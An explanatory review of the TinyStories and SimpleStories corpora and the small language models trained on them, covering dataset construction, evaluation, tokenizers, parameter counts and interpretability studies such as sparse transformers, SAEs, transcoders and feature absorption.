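# TinyStories models as a low-cost testbed for interpretability research

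## What did Eldan and Li show?

TinyStories is a corpus of about two million very short children's stories, written by large language models for training very small ones. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research introduced the corpus in *TinyStories* (2023) and showed that a model with a few million parameters, trained only on these stories, can write several paragraphs of fluent English. Such a model takes about a day to train on one graphics processor, which makes it attractive to researchers who want to study how a language model works internally but don't have a data centre.

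### Language models and their parts

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a language model predicts the next token. An embedding turns each token into a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's hidden size, or width. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, these lists then pass through a stack of layers. The number of layers is the model's depth.

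Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, so the list for "she" can take in information from the list for "Lily" a sentence earlier. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block then works on each position separately. It expands the list into a larger set of intermediate values called neurons, suppresses most of the negative ones, and compresses the result. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

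The strengths of all these connections are the model's parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them step by step to raise the probability of the correct next token. The loss measures how well the model predicts that token. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. One of Eldan and Li's narrow models ended at a loss of 2.02, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13%, and their best ended at 1.18, or about 31%.

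Nobody writes a language model's parameters by hand, so having all of them explains very little about how it works. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by its internal parts. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes the aim of the field's mechanistic branch as reverse-engineering the computation into algorithms that a person can follow. The single neuron would be the natural unit to start from, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to many unrelated things. A model with far fewer neurons might be easier to interpret, provided it can still do something worth explaining.

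### A corpus for small models

In early 2023, GPT-2 small and GPT-Neo small, which have about 125 million parameters and were trained on web text, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. Coherent English may need more parameters than that, or the problem may have been the web text, which requires a model to learn a wide range of facts and topics along with the grammar. Eldan and Li set out to test the second possibility with a corpus that kept grammar, everyday facts and a little reasoning but dropped most of the breadth. Eldan told Quanta Magazine (*Tiny Language Models Come of Age*, 2023) that he thought of children's stories after reading one to his five-year-old daughter.

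Large models tended to write repetitive children's stories unless the prompt forced variety. When Eldan simply asked GPT-4 for stories suited to four-year-olds, about a fifth were about children at the park who were scared of the slide. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 basic words that a child of three or four would know and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, a program randomly drew one word of each type and a selection of features, such as a dialogue, a plot twist, a moral or a bad ending. It then prompted GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to combine them in simple language. An even split of the word list would allow 125 million different triples. One prompt called for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", with a dialogue and a bad ending, and GPT-3.5 wrote a story about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until the thunder brings the roof down.

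The random words vary the stories' content more than their form, and 59% of the stories still contain the phrase "Once upon a time". *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) introduced a new corpus to correct this flaw.

Eldan and Li also made a variant, TinyStories-Instruct, in which instructions precede each story. The instructions are a random subset of four types: words to use, a sentence to include, a list of features and a short summary of the plot. Models trained on this variant write stories that follow the instructions.

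Most of the models in the paper have 1 to 35 million parameters and one to eight layers, and each took at most 30 hours to train on a single V100, a data-centre graphics processor from 2017.

### How GPT-4 graded the stories

Most benchmarks at the time required only a single word or short phrase, which is a poor test of whether a model can write. Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many broken off in mid-sentence, and had each model complete every opening ten times. They then gave GPT-4 each opening and completion, presented as a student's exercise. GPT-4 wrote an assessment, then gave marks out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. A model's score is an average over roughly 500 completions.

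| Model | Hidden size | Layers | Grammar | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 64 | 12 | 6.19 | 4.75 |
| TinyStories | 128 | 12 | 7.25 | 7.20 |
| TinyStories | 768 | 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 |
| TinyStories | 768 | 8 | 8.62 | 9.34 |
| GPT-2-large (774M parameters) | – | – | 6.43 | 6.04 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 8.75 | 9.93 |

A model with width 128 and a few million parameters scores higher than GPT-2-large on both measures. A model with width 768 and eight layers scores almost as high as GPT-4 on grammar. Even a model with a single layer gets respectable scores.

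In one of the openings, a mean-looking man says he wants to take a girl's cat. The one-million-parameter model kept having the girl say that she wanted to be his friend. The 28-million-parameter model wrote a coherent ending in which the man runs off with the cat and the girl never sees it again. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the man threaten her with court, then jail, the hospital, the morgue and the crematorium.

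The models learn grammar before consistency. The weakest model in the paper, with width 64 and two layers, scores 4.33 for grammar and 2.41 for consistency. Doubling the width from 64 to 128 at twelve layers adds about one point for grammar and almost two and a half for consistency. The grammar score also levels off first within a single training run. Eldan attributed this in Quanta Magazine to next-word training, which rewards a model as much for the words "I want to have" as for "ice cream", whereas a child mostly cares about the ice cream. Creativity lags furthest behind, with no TinyStories model scoring above 7.13, compared with 8.21 for GPT-4.

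Width and depth also seem to improve different abilities. Eldan and Li tested their models on short prompts that needed either a common fact or attention to what had just happened. A one-layer model with 21 million parameters completed some of the fact prompts correctly but none of the context prompts. In one, Alice had an apple and a carrot in her bag and had already given the apple away, but the model had her take out the apple again. An eight-layer model of width 64 got no facts right but kept track of the context several times. On TinyStories-Instruct, going from one layer to two at width 768 raised the score for following instructions from 5.81 to 7.97.

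The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper includes nine prompts that test factual knowledge and six that test context. The wide one-layer model also has about twenty times as many parameters as the narrow deep one, so some of the apparent effect of width may come from size. Eldan and Li call these findings "only suggestive".

Eldan and Li found two further signs that small models behave like big ones. The best model size for a given amount of computation appeared to follow a power law, as it does for large models, though they acknowledge having few data points. Adding attention heads also improved the scores of models that had few.

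GPT-4 helped write the training stories and then graded the models trained on them. Chandra Bhagavatula of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 might favour models it had helped to train, and that he would have liked to see human grades too. He did not expect this to affect comparisons between TinyStories models, which are the paper's main focus. The comparison with GPT-2 is much less reliable, because every test prompt is the opening of a children's story. The small models were trained only on such stories, which were a tiny part of GPT-2's training data. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at DeepMind, remarked that a toddler trained only on toddler tasks might outdo an adult at them. The table therefore shows that a few million parameters are enough for coherent English of one narrow kind, but not that the small models are better than GPT-2 in general.

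### Are the models just copying?

Fluent stories would be less interesting if the models had memorized them. Eldan and Li worried about outright copying, "simple template matching" (repeating a story with the names changed), and "complex template matching" (reusing an abstract plot with all the details changed).

To test whether the models copied their training data, Eldan and Li took 100 training stories, kept roughly the first 40% of each, and had the models write new endings. They then counted the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that the new endings shared with the original endings and with the training corpus. Few of the two-word runs in a typical new ending also appeared in the original ending. Most of the four- and five-word runs appeared nowhere in the training corpus.

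Eldan and Li also searched the whole corpus for the story closest to each completion. In the example they print, a boy annoys a girl and her doll with a toy laser. In the closest training story, a boy annoys a girl and her doll with a noisy horn, and that story contains 29% of the completion's two-word sequences. The plots are alike, though much of the similarity was already in the opening the model was given.

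In another test, Eldan and Li removed from TinyStories-Instruct every entry that combined two kinds of instruction, a plot summary and a list of required words. They trained a 33-million-parameter model on the rest, then gave it a prompt containing both. The model used all the required words and roughly followed the summary, in which a jealous bus has an operation to make it go faster, but it left out the operation.

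These tests rule out copying and swapped names. Eldan and Li admit that they cannot rule out complex template matching, because there is no good measure of what makes a plot new. A later paper, Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), gives some idea of how much simple patterns can account for. Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter model on TinyStories and compared its predictions with rules that only count which token followed similar recent tokens in the training text. The best-fitting rule agreed with the model's top choice 79% of the time, compared with 68% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Nguyen picked the rule after seeing the model's prediction, from a set that can include hundreds of rules, so the figure describes the predictions without explaining them. It still suggests that most word-by-word choices in these stories don't require complex computation,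 though it is little evidence about how the model produces plots.

### What Eldan and Li saw inside the models

The claim that drew interpretability researchers to TinyStories takes up a few pages near the end of the paper and rests on very little data.

To study attention, Eldan and Li used a model with a single layer, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. With only one layer, the heads act directly on the output. They plotted what each head attended to in one short passage about Lucy and Tom looking for a banana. In several heads, attention was positional, with each token attending to tokens at a fixed distance before it. That distance differed from head to head. In other heads, attention depended on meaning. In one, the words "the" and "a" attended to "banana", in another they attended to "park", and in a third most words attended to the names "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li suggest that nearby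 words are enough to predict "the" or "and", while predicting "banana" requires information from further back.

For neurons, they ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through a one-million-parameter model of width 64 and noted which tokens activated a given neuron most strongly. They report on four neurons:

- the first neuron in the second-to-last layer, which responded to pronouns acting as the subject of a sentence
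- the second neuron in the same layer, which responded to verbs of action
- the first neuron in another layer, which responded to adjectives
- the neuron with the highest activation anywhere in the model, which responded to the first appearance of the main character

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so taking the first ones is a fair way to avoid cherry-picking. Eldan and Li chose the fourth neuron deliberately. They compared these four with two neurons from GPT2-XL on the same 20 stories and found no apparent role for either GPT2-XL neuron.

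Comparing four neurons with two is more an illustration than a measurement, and the comparison is uneven in other ways. The GPT2-XL neurons come from about a quarter of the way up a 48-layer network, while the first two TinyStories neurons come from near the top of theirs. If a GPT2-XL neuron responds to legal prose, for example, 20 children's stories would not reveal it. Eldan and Li call the evidence "preliminary" and the section "by no means exhaustive", but in their conclusion they claim "much higher interpretability" without that qualification. Korznikov and colleagues later scored neurons systematically, and two small TinyStories models of ordinary design scored 0.565 and 0.605 on a scale where guessing would score 0.5.

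### Why do such small models become fluent?

The obvious explanation for why a small model can learn from TinyStories is that the stories imitate the simple language from which children learn to speak. Many later researchers have described the corpus in roughly these terms.

*Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models* (Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for the idea. The researchers filtered ordinary training text, much of it from books and the web, down to passages made almost entirely of the 21,036 words found in transcripts of speech to children. A model with 165 million parameters trained on these passages averaged 0.64 on eight language tasks restricted to the same vocabulary. Pythia 1B, an open model six times larger trained on unrestricted text, averaged 0.62. On the full versions of the tasks, the small model averaged 0.56 and Pythia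 averaged 0.61.

Filtering by vocabulary makes text easier for a person to read and also makes the next word easier to predict, so the two effects are hard to separate. They usually go together. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports lower entropy rates, meaning less uncertainty per word, for children's stories, whether people or AI wrote them. The same problem affects an experiment by Velasco and Roque (2025) in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*. They used a language model to rewrite educational web pages in plainer English, then trained models of 28 to 500 million parameters on each version. Shrinking the model hurt prediction much less on the plain version, but the rewriting had also nearly halved the number of distinct words. After further training, the choice of version hardly affected scores on language-understanding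 tasks. The smallest models averaged 67.1 with plain text and 67.4 with the original.

In *Readability ≠ Learnability*, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to generate two story corpora that differ in reading level but share the same kinds of story features. Each contains about a billion tokens. For LlamaTales-Jr, they followed the TinyStories recipe and asked for childlike words and stories suited to young readers. For LlamaTales-GRE, they asked for prose suited to college graduates, with vocabulary at the level of the GRE, the American graduate-school entrance test. On the Flesch–Kincaid scale, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, the first corpus scores 2.2 and the second 9.6. They then trained models of 262,000 to 33 million parameters on each corpus, had every model continue 1,000 story openings, and used a much larger Llama model to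 rate the coherence of the continuations from 1 to 100.

Models trained on adult prose were about as coherent as those trained on childlike language, which is evidence against childlike language being the cause. On openings from its own corpus, the 33-million-parameter GRE model was about as coherent as Llama-3.1-70B, a model about two thousand times its size. The GRE models also became coherent sooner, scoring above 85 after one pass through the data, while models trained on TinyStories or LlamaTales-Jr started lower and took longer to catch up.

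Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that readability does not explain why small models become fluent, and they warn against explaining language models by analogy with child development. They suggest the explanation is statistical simplicity, meaning that the training text repeats the same short token sequences. In equal samples, all the machine-written corpora contained far fewer distinct n-grams than web text. Models trained on these corpora were nearly as coherent as their training data, while models trained on web text were much less coherent than theirs. FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, is about as hard to read as LlamaTales-GRE but much harder for a small model to learn.

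The negative claim is convincing because the two story corpora share a generator and a recipe, but the positive claim is less secure. Besides having different n-grams, web text covers more subjects than machine-written stories and is less coherent to begin with (77 against 94 for the GRE stories). Among the synthetic corpora, the expected relationship is even reversed, since LlamaTales-GRE has about twice as many distinct two-token runs as LlamaTales-Jr, yet its models became coherent faster. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick themselves treat n-gram diversity as a proxy for some broader kind of regularity.

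None of this contradicts Eldan and Li, who made no strong claim about childlike words and originally suspected that the breadth of web text overwhelms small models. The LlamaTales experiments also show a drawback of removing that breadth. The small models lost much of their coherence when given openings from a corpus other than their own. Models trained on the GRE stories did badly on the children's stories, although the same Llama model had written both.

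## Which dataset and models suit a small budget?

A first project may not require any training, because researchers have released dozens of TinyStories models that can run on an ordinary laptop. Training your own makes sense when the research question is about the corpus, the architecture or the random starting values. The models based on SimpleStories, the newer corpus, take up to 12 hours to train on one A100, while most of Eldan and Li's models take up to 30 hours on a V100. The A100 is a faster processor, so the shorter time doesn't mean that the newer stories are easier to learn.

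### Starting from a released model

Eldan and Li released models of several sizes, including versions that follow instructions. Another public collection, delphi-suite, has models with as few as 50,000 parameters and some that use Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. To study how a model changes during training, researchers can use the 35 models released by Korznikov and colleagues, which come with a snapshot at every tenth of the run.

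Noa Nabeshima, a member of the SimpleStories team, built *TinyModel* for interpretability research and trained it for three passes over a cleaned version of TinyStories. It has four layers and 44 million parameters. Unlike most transformers, it has no layer normalisation, a step that rescales the list of numbers entering each block. Rescaling makes the effect of each number depend on all the others, so without it the model's computations are easier to trace.

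To help with polysemantic neurons, TinyModel also includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for its attention outputs and transcoders for its MLP blocks. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations, the values inside the model at a given token, as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features and hope each one responds to a single thing. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. With these tools, a newcomer can start by looking at features.

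*How polysemantic can one neuron be?* (Anders, 2024) is an example of what one person can do with such materials. Working in an online notebook, Anders used a released two-layer TinyStories model and a 32,768-feature SAE that other researchers had trained on its second MLP block. Each feature is a weighting of the block's neurons, and Anders checked which neuron had the largest weight in each feature. Many neurons had the largest weight in only a handful of features, but neuron 703 had the largest weight in 475.

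Anders then labelled about 150 of these features by reading the ten passages that activated each one most strongly. Some made the model more likely to write "Once upon a time", some an exclamation mark at a happy moment, and others a plausible verb.

The count of 475 probably overstates how many things the neuron does, since a neuron ranks first even if its weight is only slightly larger than the next one's. The features that were easiest to label hardly depended on neuron 703, and those that depended on it most were harder to interpret. The SAE also reproduced the real activations imperfectly. Replacing them with its output raised the model's loss by about 25%, compared with 115% for removing the block's contribution.

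A bug in Anders's code once fed activations from the wrong layer into the SAE, and the top passages for some features still seemed to have something in common. Anders wondered whether different layers store features in similar directions. The result is also a reason to distrust feature labels based on only a few top passages.

### What is wrong with TinyStories?

TinyStories has well-known faults as a training corpus. In a list of project ideas cited in *SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025), the safety lab Apollo Research asked for a better version, describing the original as "very formulaic, small" and noting that it "has unusual unicode characters in it".

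TinyStories repeats stock phrases such as "Once upon a time", and 28% of its stories contain "there was a little". Some stories are duplicates, and others contain garbled characters, probably from an encoding error. Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing SimpleStories*, add that the vocabulary is not restricted enough, since it includes some complex or misspelled words. The "bad ending" instruction sometimes produced disturbing stories because the main characters are usually children.

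The stories are also short, averaging about 175 words. In a feedback document for the SimpleStories project, Joseph Bloom complained that much of the interesting behaviour probably needs longer contexts. The main corpus also doesn't label each story's content, which makes it hard to find all the stories about betrayal, for example. TinyStories-Instruct labels only a few features.

Cleaning TinyStories can remove the garbled text and duplicates, and Nabeshima has published a cleaned version, but cleaning can't make the remaining stories more varied. More variety doesn't suit every project, as the SimpleStories team acknowledges, because formulaic stories presumably lead to a simpler model.

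### How SimpleStories forces variety

Newer language models don't necessarily write varied stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts. Eleven words, including "Elias" and "clockmaker", occurred in 88.3% of the stories and accounted for much of their sameness.

SimpleStories used GPT-4o-mini and, like TinyStories, varied the prompts to make the stories diverse. Instead of three random words, each prompt specifies a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature. One example specifies stories about responsibility that include secret societies, in a lyric style and with inner monologue. The 63 themes, 48 topics, 23 styles and 26 narrative features make about 1.8 million combinations. Half the prompts also include a grammatical feature, such as the progressive aspect, and a third include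 an author persona, such as a pedant or "someone evil".

The prompt also sets the part of speech and first letter of the opening word, so that stories don't all begin the same way. The model writes several stories per request to save money, and the team labels each story with its prompt settings. The dataset has about two million stories in English and another two million in Japanese. There are fewer options in other languages. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 languages of India, but has at most about 13,000 stories in each.

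| | TinyStories | SimpleStories |
|---|---|---|
| Most common four-word phrase | "once upon a time" (59.4% of stories) | "took a deep breath" (7.5%) |
| Average length in words | 175 | 225 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Stories with a common grammatical pattern | 100% | 88.9% |

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* reports these measurements. The last row is based on the 100 most frequent sequences of six parts of speech in each corpus. Some details still recur in SimpleStories. For example, a girl named Mia appears in 3% of stories and a boy named Leo in nearly as many. The team also had GPT-4o-mini rate small batches of stories, and it rated SimpleStories much more diverse than TinyStories and about as simple. These ratings are weaker evidence than the phrase counts because GPT-4o-mini also wrote SimpleStories.

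The labels are less reliable than they look. When the team gave GPT-4o-mini 200 stories and the full list of options, it identified the labelled topic for 49% of them, the theme for 22.5%, the narrative feature for 15.5% and the style for 14.5%. Random guessing would score between about 2% and 4%, so the labels carry some information. Some errors may be near misses, since the topics include both "hidden treasures" and "treasure hunts". The team treats the figures as a lower bound.

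A researcher who selects stories by style should read a sample first, because style was the kind of label that GPT-4o-mini recovered least accurately. *Stories in Space* (2026), a study of how a larger model's internal state changes as it processes a story, selected by style, drawing 500 stories from each of five categories.

### Does the corpus make a model easier to interpret?

The SimpleStories abstract claims better interpretability, and the most direct evidence is a comparison of two small models, one trained on each corpus. Both have a single layer, 8 million parameters and bilinear MLP blocks, which multiply two linear functions of the input together instead of suppressing negative values as ordinary blocks do. Researchers can therefore calculate from the weights alone how strongly each token promotes each possible next token.

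The team calculated about 10 million of these connections for each model and sorted the 10,000 strongest. In both models, many of these joined fragments of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". The TinyStories model had more connections between whole words, and its strongest connection ran from the start of a story to "once". Roughly 6 to 10% of its strongest connections involved stray characters.

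A researcher studying that model would spend some effort explaining encoding errors. But a cleaned copy of TinyStories should fix that too, and a connection from "once" to "upon" is not hard to understand. The comparison shows that flaws in the corpus end up in the weights, which is a good reason to use clean text, but not that the SimpleStories model is easier to interpret overall. The team concedes that there is no good substitute yet for researchers' own judgement of which model is easier to work with.

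SimpleStories is the better default for a new project because of its labels and clean text. TinyStories is still the better choice for repeating or extending earlier work.

### The tokenizer matters as much as the stories

The team also claims that its five models, with 1.25 to 35 million parameters, write better than Eldan and Li's TinyStories-33M. It had a GPT model score 200 stories from each model on a 100-point scale for originality, coherence, grammar and quality, and reports that its models scored higher on every measure. On grammar, though, TinyStories-33M nearly matched the best SimpleStories model. The originality scores are hard to interpret, because a model loses points for faithfully imitating a formulaic corpus.

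A larger problem is that the models differ in their tokenizers as well as their training stories. TinyStories-33M uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, which has 50,257 tokens and was made for web text. The SimpleStories models use a tokenizer built from the SimpleStories corpus, with only 4,096 tokens, including common prefixes and endings such as "un" and "ing".

The team measured the effect by training its largest model on SimpleStories with each tokenizer. With the same stories and architecture, the custom tokenizer raised the coherence score by 26.7 points and the quality score by 27.5. It also cut the model from 65 million parameters to 35 million. Better stories therefore can't explain all of the model's lead over TinyStories-33M. Architecture also explains some of it, since TinyStories-33M improved when the team rebuilt it on the newer Llama design.

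No one has yet trained a TinyStories model with a tokenizer made for TinyStories, a gap the team lists among the paper's limitations. Until someone does, we won't know how large an advantage the stories themselves provide, but a small tokenizer fitted to the corpus looks worthwhile whichever corpus a researcher picks.

### How big is a 33M model?

Vocabulary has a large effect on the size of a small model, because the embedding needs a separate list of numbers for every token. In a standard layer of width *w*, attention has four matrices of *w* × *w* parameters and the MLP block has two of *w* × 4*w*, which makes about 12*w*² in total. TinyStories-33M has four layers, a width of 768 and the full GPT-2 vocabulary:

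- The layers have 4 × 12 × 768² ≈ 28 million parameters.
- The token embedding has 50,257 × 768 ≈ 39 million.
- With position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the text, the total is about 68 million.

*TinyStories-33M* has 68 million parameters in total, 28 million of them in its layers, so neither count matches its name. The weights file Eldan posted is 291 MB, whereas 33 million parameters at four bytes each would need only 132 MB. Eldan and Li write that they kept only the 10,000 most common tokens, which would shrink the embedding to about 8 million parameters and the total to about 36 million, excluding position embeddings. But the released model has an embedding for all 50,257 tokens.

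The numbers in SimpleStories model names, unlike those in TinyStories names, include every parameter. TinyStories-33M has about 54 times as many parameters as SimpleStories-1.25M, although the numbers in their names differ by a factor of only 26. SimpleStories-1.25M has four layers and a width of 128, and its embedding has about half a million parameters. With the GPT-2 vocabulary, the embedding would need 6.4 million, five times as many as the whole model has now.

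TinyModel has the same depth and width as TinyStories-33M, but its vocabulary of 10,000 tokens reduces its total to 44 million parameters, even though it uses separate matrices for input and output. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses a web-text model of almost the same shape as TinyStories-33M and gives its size as 67 million parameters. It is safest to recalculate parameter counts from width, depth and vocabulary size before comparing two small models.

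### How many layers?

In Eldan and Li's tests at width 768, most of the gain in consistency from adding layers came by the fourth layer. The two-layer model scored 8.42 and the four-layer model scored 9.01, not far below the eight-layer model.

A one-layer model is the easiest to study and suits methods that involve analysing the weights directly, but it often loses track of the story. Two layers are enough to follow instructions fairly well. Four layers are a sensible default for most other questions, and the width can be less than 768. A four-layer model with width 256 scored 7.76 for consistency. With a 4,096-token vocabulary, a model of that size would have about 4 million parameters.

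Studying more abstract properties may require a deeper model. The SimpleStories paper used probes, simple classifiers that predict a story's labels from a model's activations. In the models with 30 and 35 million parameters, the probes were about 30% less accurate near the first layers, and the best results came from layer 6 of the ten-layer model. Probes on the four-layer SimpleStories-1.25M often reached only half the best accuracy, though that model is also much narrower, so depth may not be the only cause. A researcher looking for where a model represents a story's theme should probably start with one of the larger models.

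## What have these models taught researchers?

Methods that look for features inside a model are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer, and being able to train the model in a day doesn't change that. Most ordinary neurons are polysemantic, so researchers use SAEs and transcoders to look for better units. But an SAE might rebuild a model's activations accurately from dictionary items that play no part in the model's computation, and researchers couldn't tell this from the passages that activate those items. Earlier tests used artificial data with planted features, or models trained on hand-made tasks such as modular arithmetic, which have known answers but contain no natural language.

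Korznikov and colleagues tried to fill this gap with the Sparse Transformer, a TinyStories model built so that its neurons can serve as ground truth.

### A language model with an answer key

The Sparse Transformer has five layers and a width of 256. Its MLP blocks compute

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

where x is the list of numbers entering the block. Each neuron has a row in V_in, its key, which determines what activates it. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. Each neuron also has a column in V_out, its value vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The output at any token is therefore a sum of at most K known vectors, which is the kind of answer that SAEs and transcoders look for.

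The 35 models in the study cover every combination of seven block sizes, from 256 to 16,384 neurons, and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit). Each model trained on about 4.9 billion tokens. Allowing fewer active neurons raises the loss and adding neurons lowers it, roughly as

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per block divided by 256. Cutting K from 64 to 8 costs about as much as a 2.3-fold increase in neurons wins back. All 35 models share one random seed, so the grid can't show how much the results vary from run to run.

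Most of the study uses the model with 8,192 neurons per block and K = 8. To measure how interpretable its neurons are, Korznikov and colleagues picked 100 at random. GPT-4o-mini read the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and wrote a description. Using only that description, it then sorted 20 new passages into those that activated the neuron and those that didn't. The score is the average share of passages it sorted correctly.

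| Model | Neurons per block | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
| Dense, same block size | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Guessing | – | – | 0.5 |

The dense model with the same block size does only slightly better than the other two, so most of the gain comes from the limit on active neurons. Korznikov and colleagues also inspected 20 random neurons of the sparse model and found a specific role for each. One responds to throwing, another to loud noises, and a third to the colon or dash after a phrase like "she saw something strange", just before the story reveals what she saw.

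The dense models' scores weaken Eldan and Li's suggestion that small models have more readable neurons. All three models are tiny, yet a description of a typical neuron is little help in predicting when it will fire, so small size alone doesn't seem to make neurons readable.

The two studies differ in their models and measures, though. Eldan and Li judged a handful of neurons by eye, from their strongest activations, in a model of width 64. Korznikov and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort passages that could include weaker activations too. A neuron that responds strongly to one thing and weakly to many unrelated things would pass the first test but do badly on the second. Korznikov and colleagues also didn't score a large model the same way, so neurons in small models may still be somewhat easier to interpret than those in large ones.

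### Eleven neurons that predict "eat"

Readable neurons are more useful if they also explain what the model does. Korznikov and colleagues took a prompt from the original TinyStories paper, "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", to which their model adds "eat" with a probability of 0.98. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability, then searched for a small circuit that passes two tests:

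- Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, divided by the normal probability. A perfect circuit scores 1.
- Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's own neurons set to zero instead. Here a perfect circuit scores 0.

A circuit of 11 of the model's about 41,000 neurons had a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Removing 11 random neurons instead barely changed the probability.

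The circuit has three parts. Some neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to a character's hunger and to whether the text has named someone. Neurons in the last three layers then promote verbs, especially "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat", "eating" and "ate" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

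They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. Counting the first prompt, 15 of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Completeness was less consistent. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left "mirror" with 90% of its original probability. Other neurons can evidently produce the same prediction, so a small circuit may be one of several routes to an answer.

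These are also easy cases. The model gave the expected word a probability of at least 0.8 in every prompt, and several of the prompts are close to stock phrases. The circuits include only MLP neurons, so they don't explain what the attention heads do. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), which used TinyStories to study another architecture designed for interpretability, states that highly intricate circuits were not expected to form on such simple text.

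### Do SAEs or transcoders find the right features?

Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on the third layer's MLP block, whose true features they already knew. Both matched the block in having 8,192 dictionary items, of which eight could be active at once. The SAE worked from the block's output and the transcoder from its input.

For each true value vector, the researchers found the most similar vector in the learned dictionary and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. The transcoder also reproduced the output with about a quarter of the SAE's error. But a cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so even the transcoder's matches were only rough for many neurons.

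One objection is that the test favours transcoders by design. A transcoder multiplies its input by one matrix, keeps the K largest results and multiplies them by a second matrix. The Sparse Transformer's MLP block does almost exactly the same thing, so a transcoder could succeed by becoming a copy of it.

Korznikov and colleagues reply in an appendix that the transcoder has the harder task, because it isn't given the output it must produce and has to learn both the keys and the value vectors. They add that the test suits SAEs unusually well, since every output is a sum of a few items from a fixed dictionary. The SAE could learn the correct dictionary but fails to do so.

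They also changed the rule for choosing active items so that the transcoder no longer matched the block exactly. It won every time:

| Rule for active items | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per token (as in the block) | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| 4 per token | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| 16 per token | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK (limit shared across a batch of tokens) | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries) | 0.559 | 0.365 |

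The reply answers only the narrow objection that the transcoder needs an exact match. A broader objection remains, because every transcoder in the table has the same basic shape as the block, with two matrices and a sparse step in between. The result is good evidence that transcoders do better when a block's true computation is sparse. It does not establish whether an ordinary block's computation is sparse in this sense, and the ranking may not hold in larger models.

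### How neurons become polysemantic

The superposition hypothesis is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. It holds that a dense block approximates a much wider sparse one, so each neuron in the dense block has to represent several features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by training a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse block of 8,192.

They then checked which neurons in the copy were active when each original neuron was active. About 20 neurons in the copy accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one original neuron. Conversely, it took about 150 original neurons to account for the same share of the activity associated with one neuron in the copy. One neuron in the copy combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they", words that follow "together" and expressions of time after "upon".

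Averaging the weights of the originals mixed into a copy neuron, in proportion to their shares, gives a vector whose cosine similarity with the neuron's real weights is about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled data. Originals that often fire together also tend to share neurons in the copy. The experiment shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons of the kind the hypothesis predicts, but it can't establish that neurons in ordinary models arise this way, because those models weren't trained to imitate a sparse original.

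### Features with holes in them

Nabeshima used TinyModel to study a different fault in SAEs. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on female names and on words such as "she" and "girl". An SAE with 1,000 features had a nearly identical feature, but it often did not fire on "Lily" and "Sue", which had features of their own.

Researchers call this feature absorption. Training penalises an SAE for having many active features, and "Lily" always implies a female character. The SAE can therefore use one feature instead of two by building "female" into the "Lily" feature and leaving the general feature inactive. The label "female words" would then be wrong for the general feature, because it misses one of the most common names in the corpus. In still larger SAEs, the general feature disappears and only features for particular names remain.

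*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this problem by ordering the features and training the SAE on several nested sets of them at once, from a short run at the start of the list up to the whole list. Each set has to reconstruct the activations by itself. The short sets often have no "Lily" feature, so the general feature has to cover Lily too. Later features can then specialise without leaving gaps in what the earlier ones cover. Each training step uses ten nested sets, and training takes about 1.5 times as long as usual.

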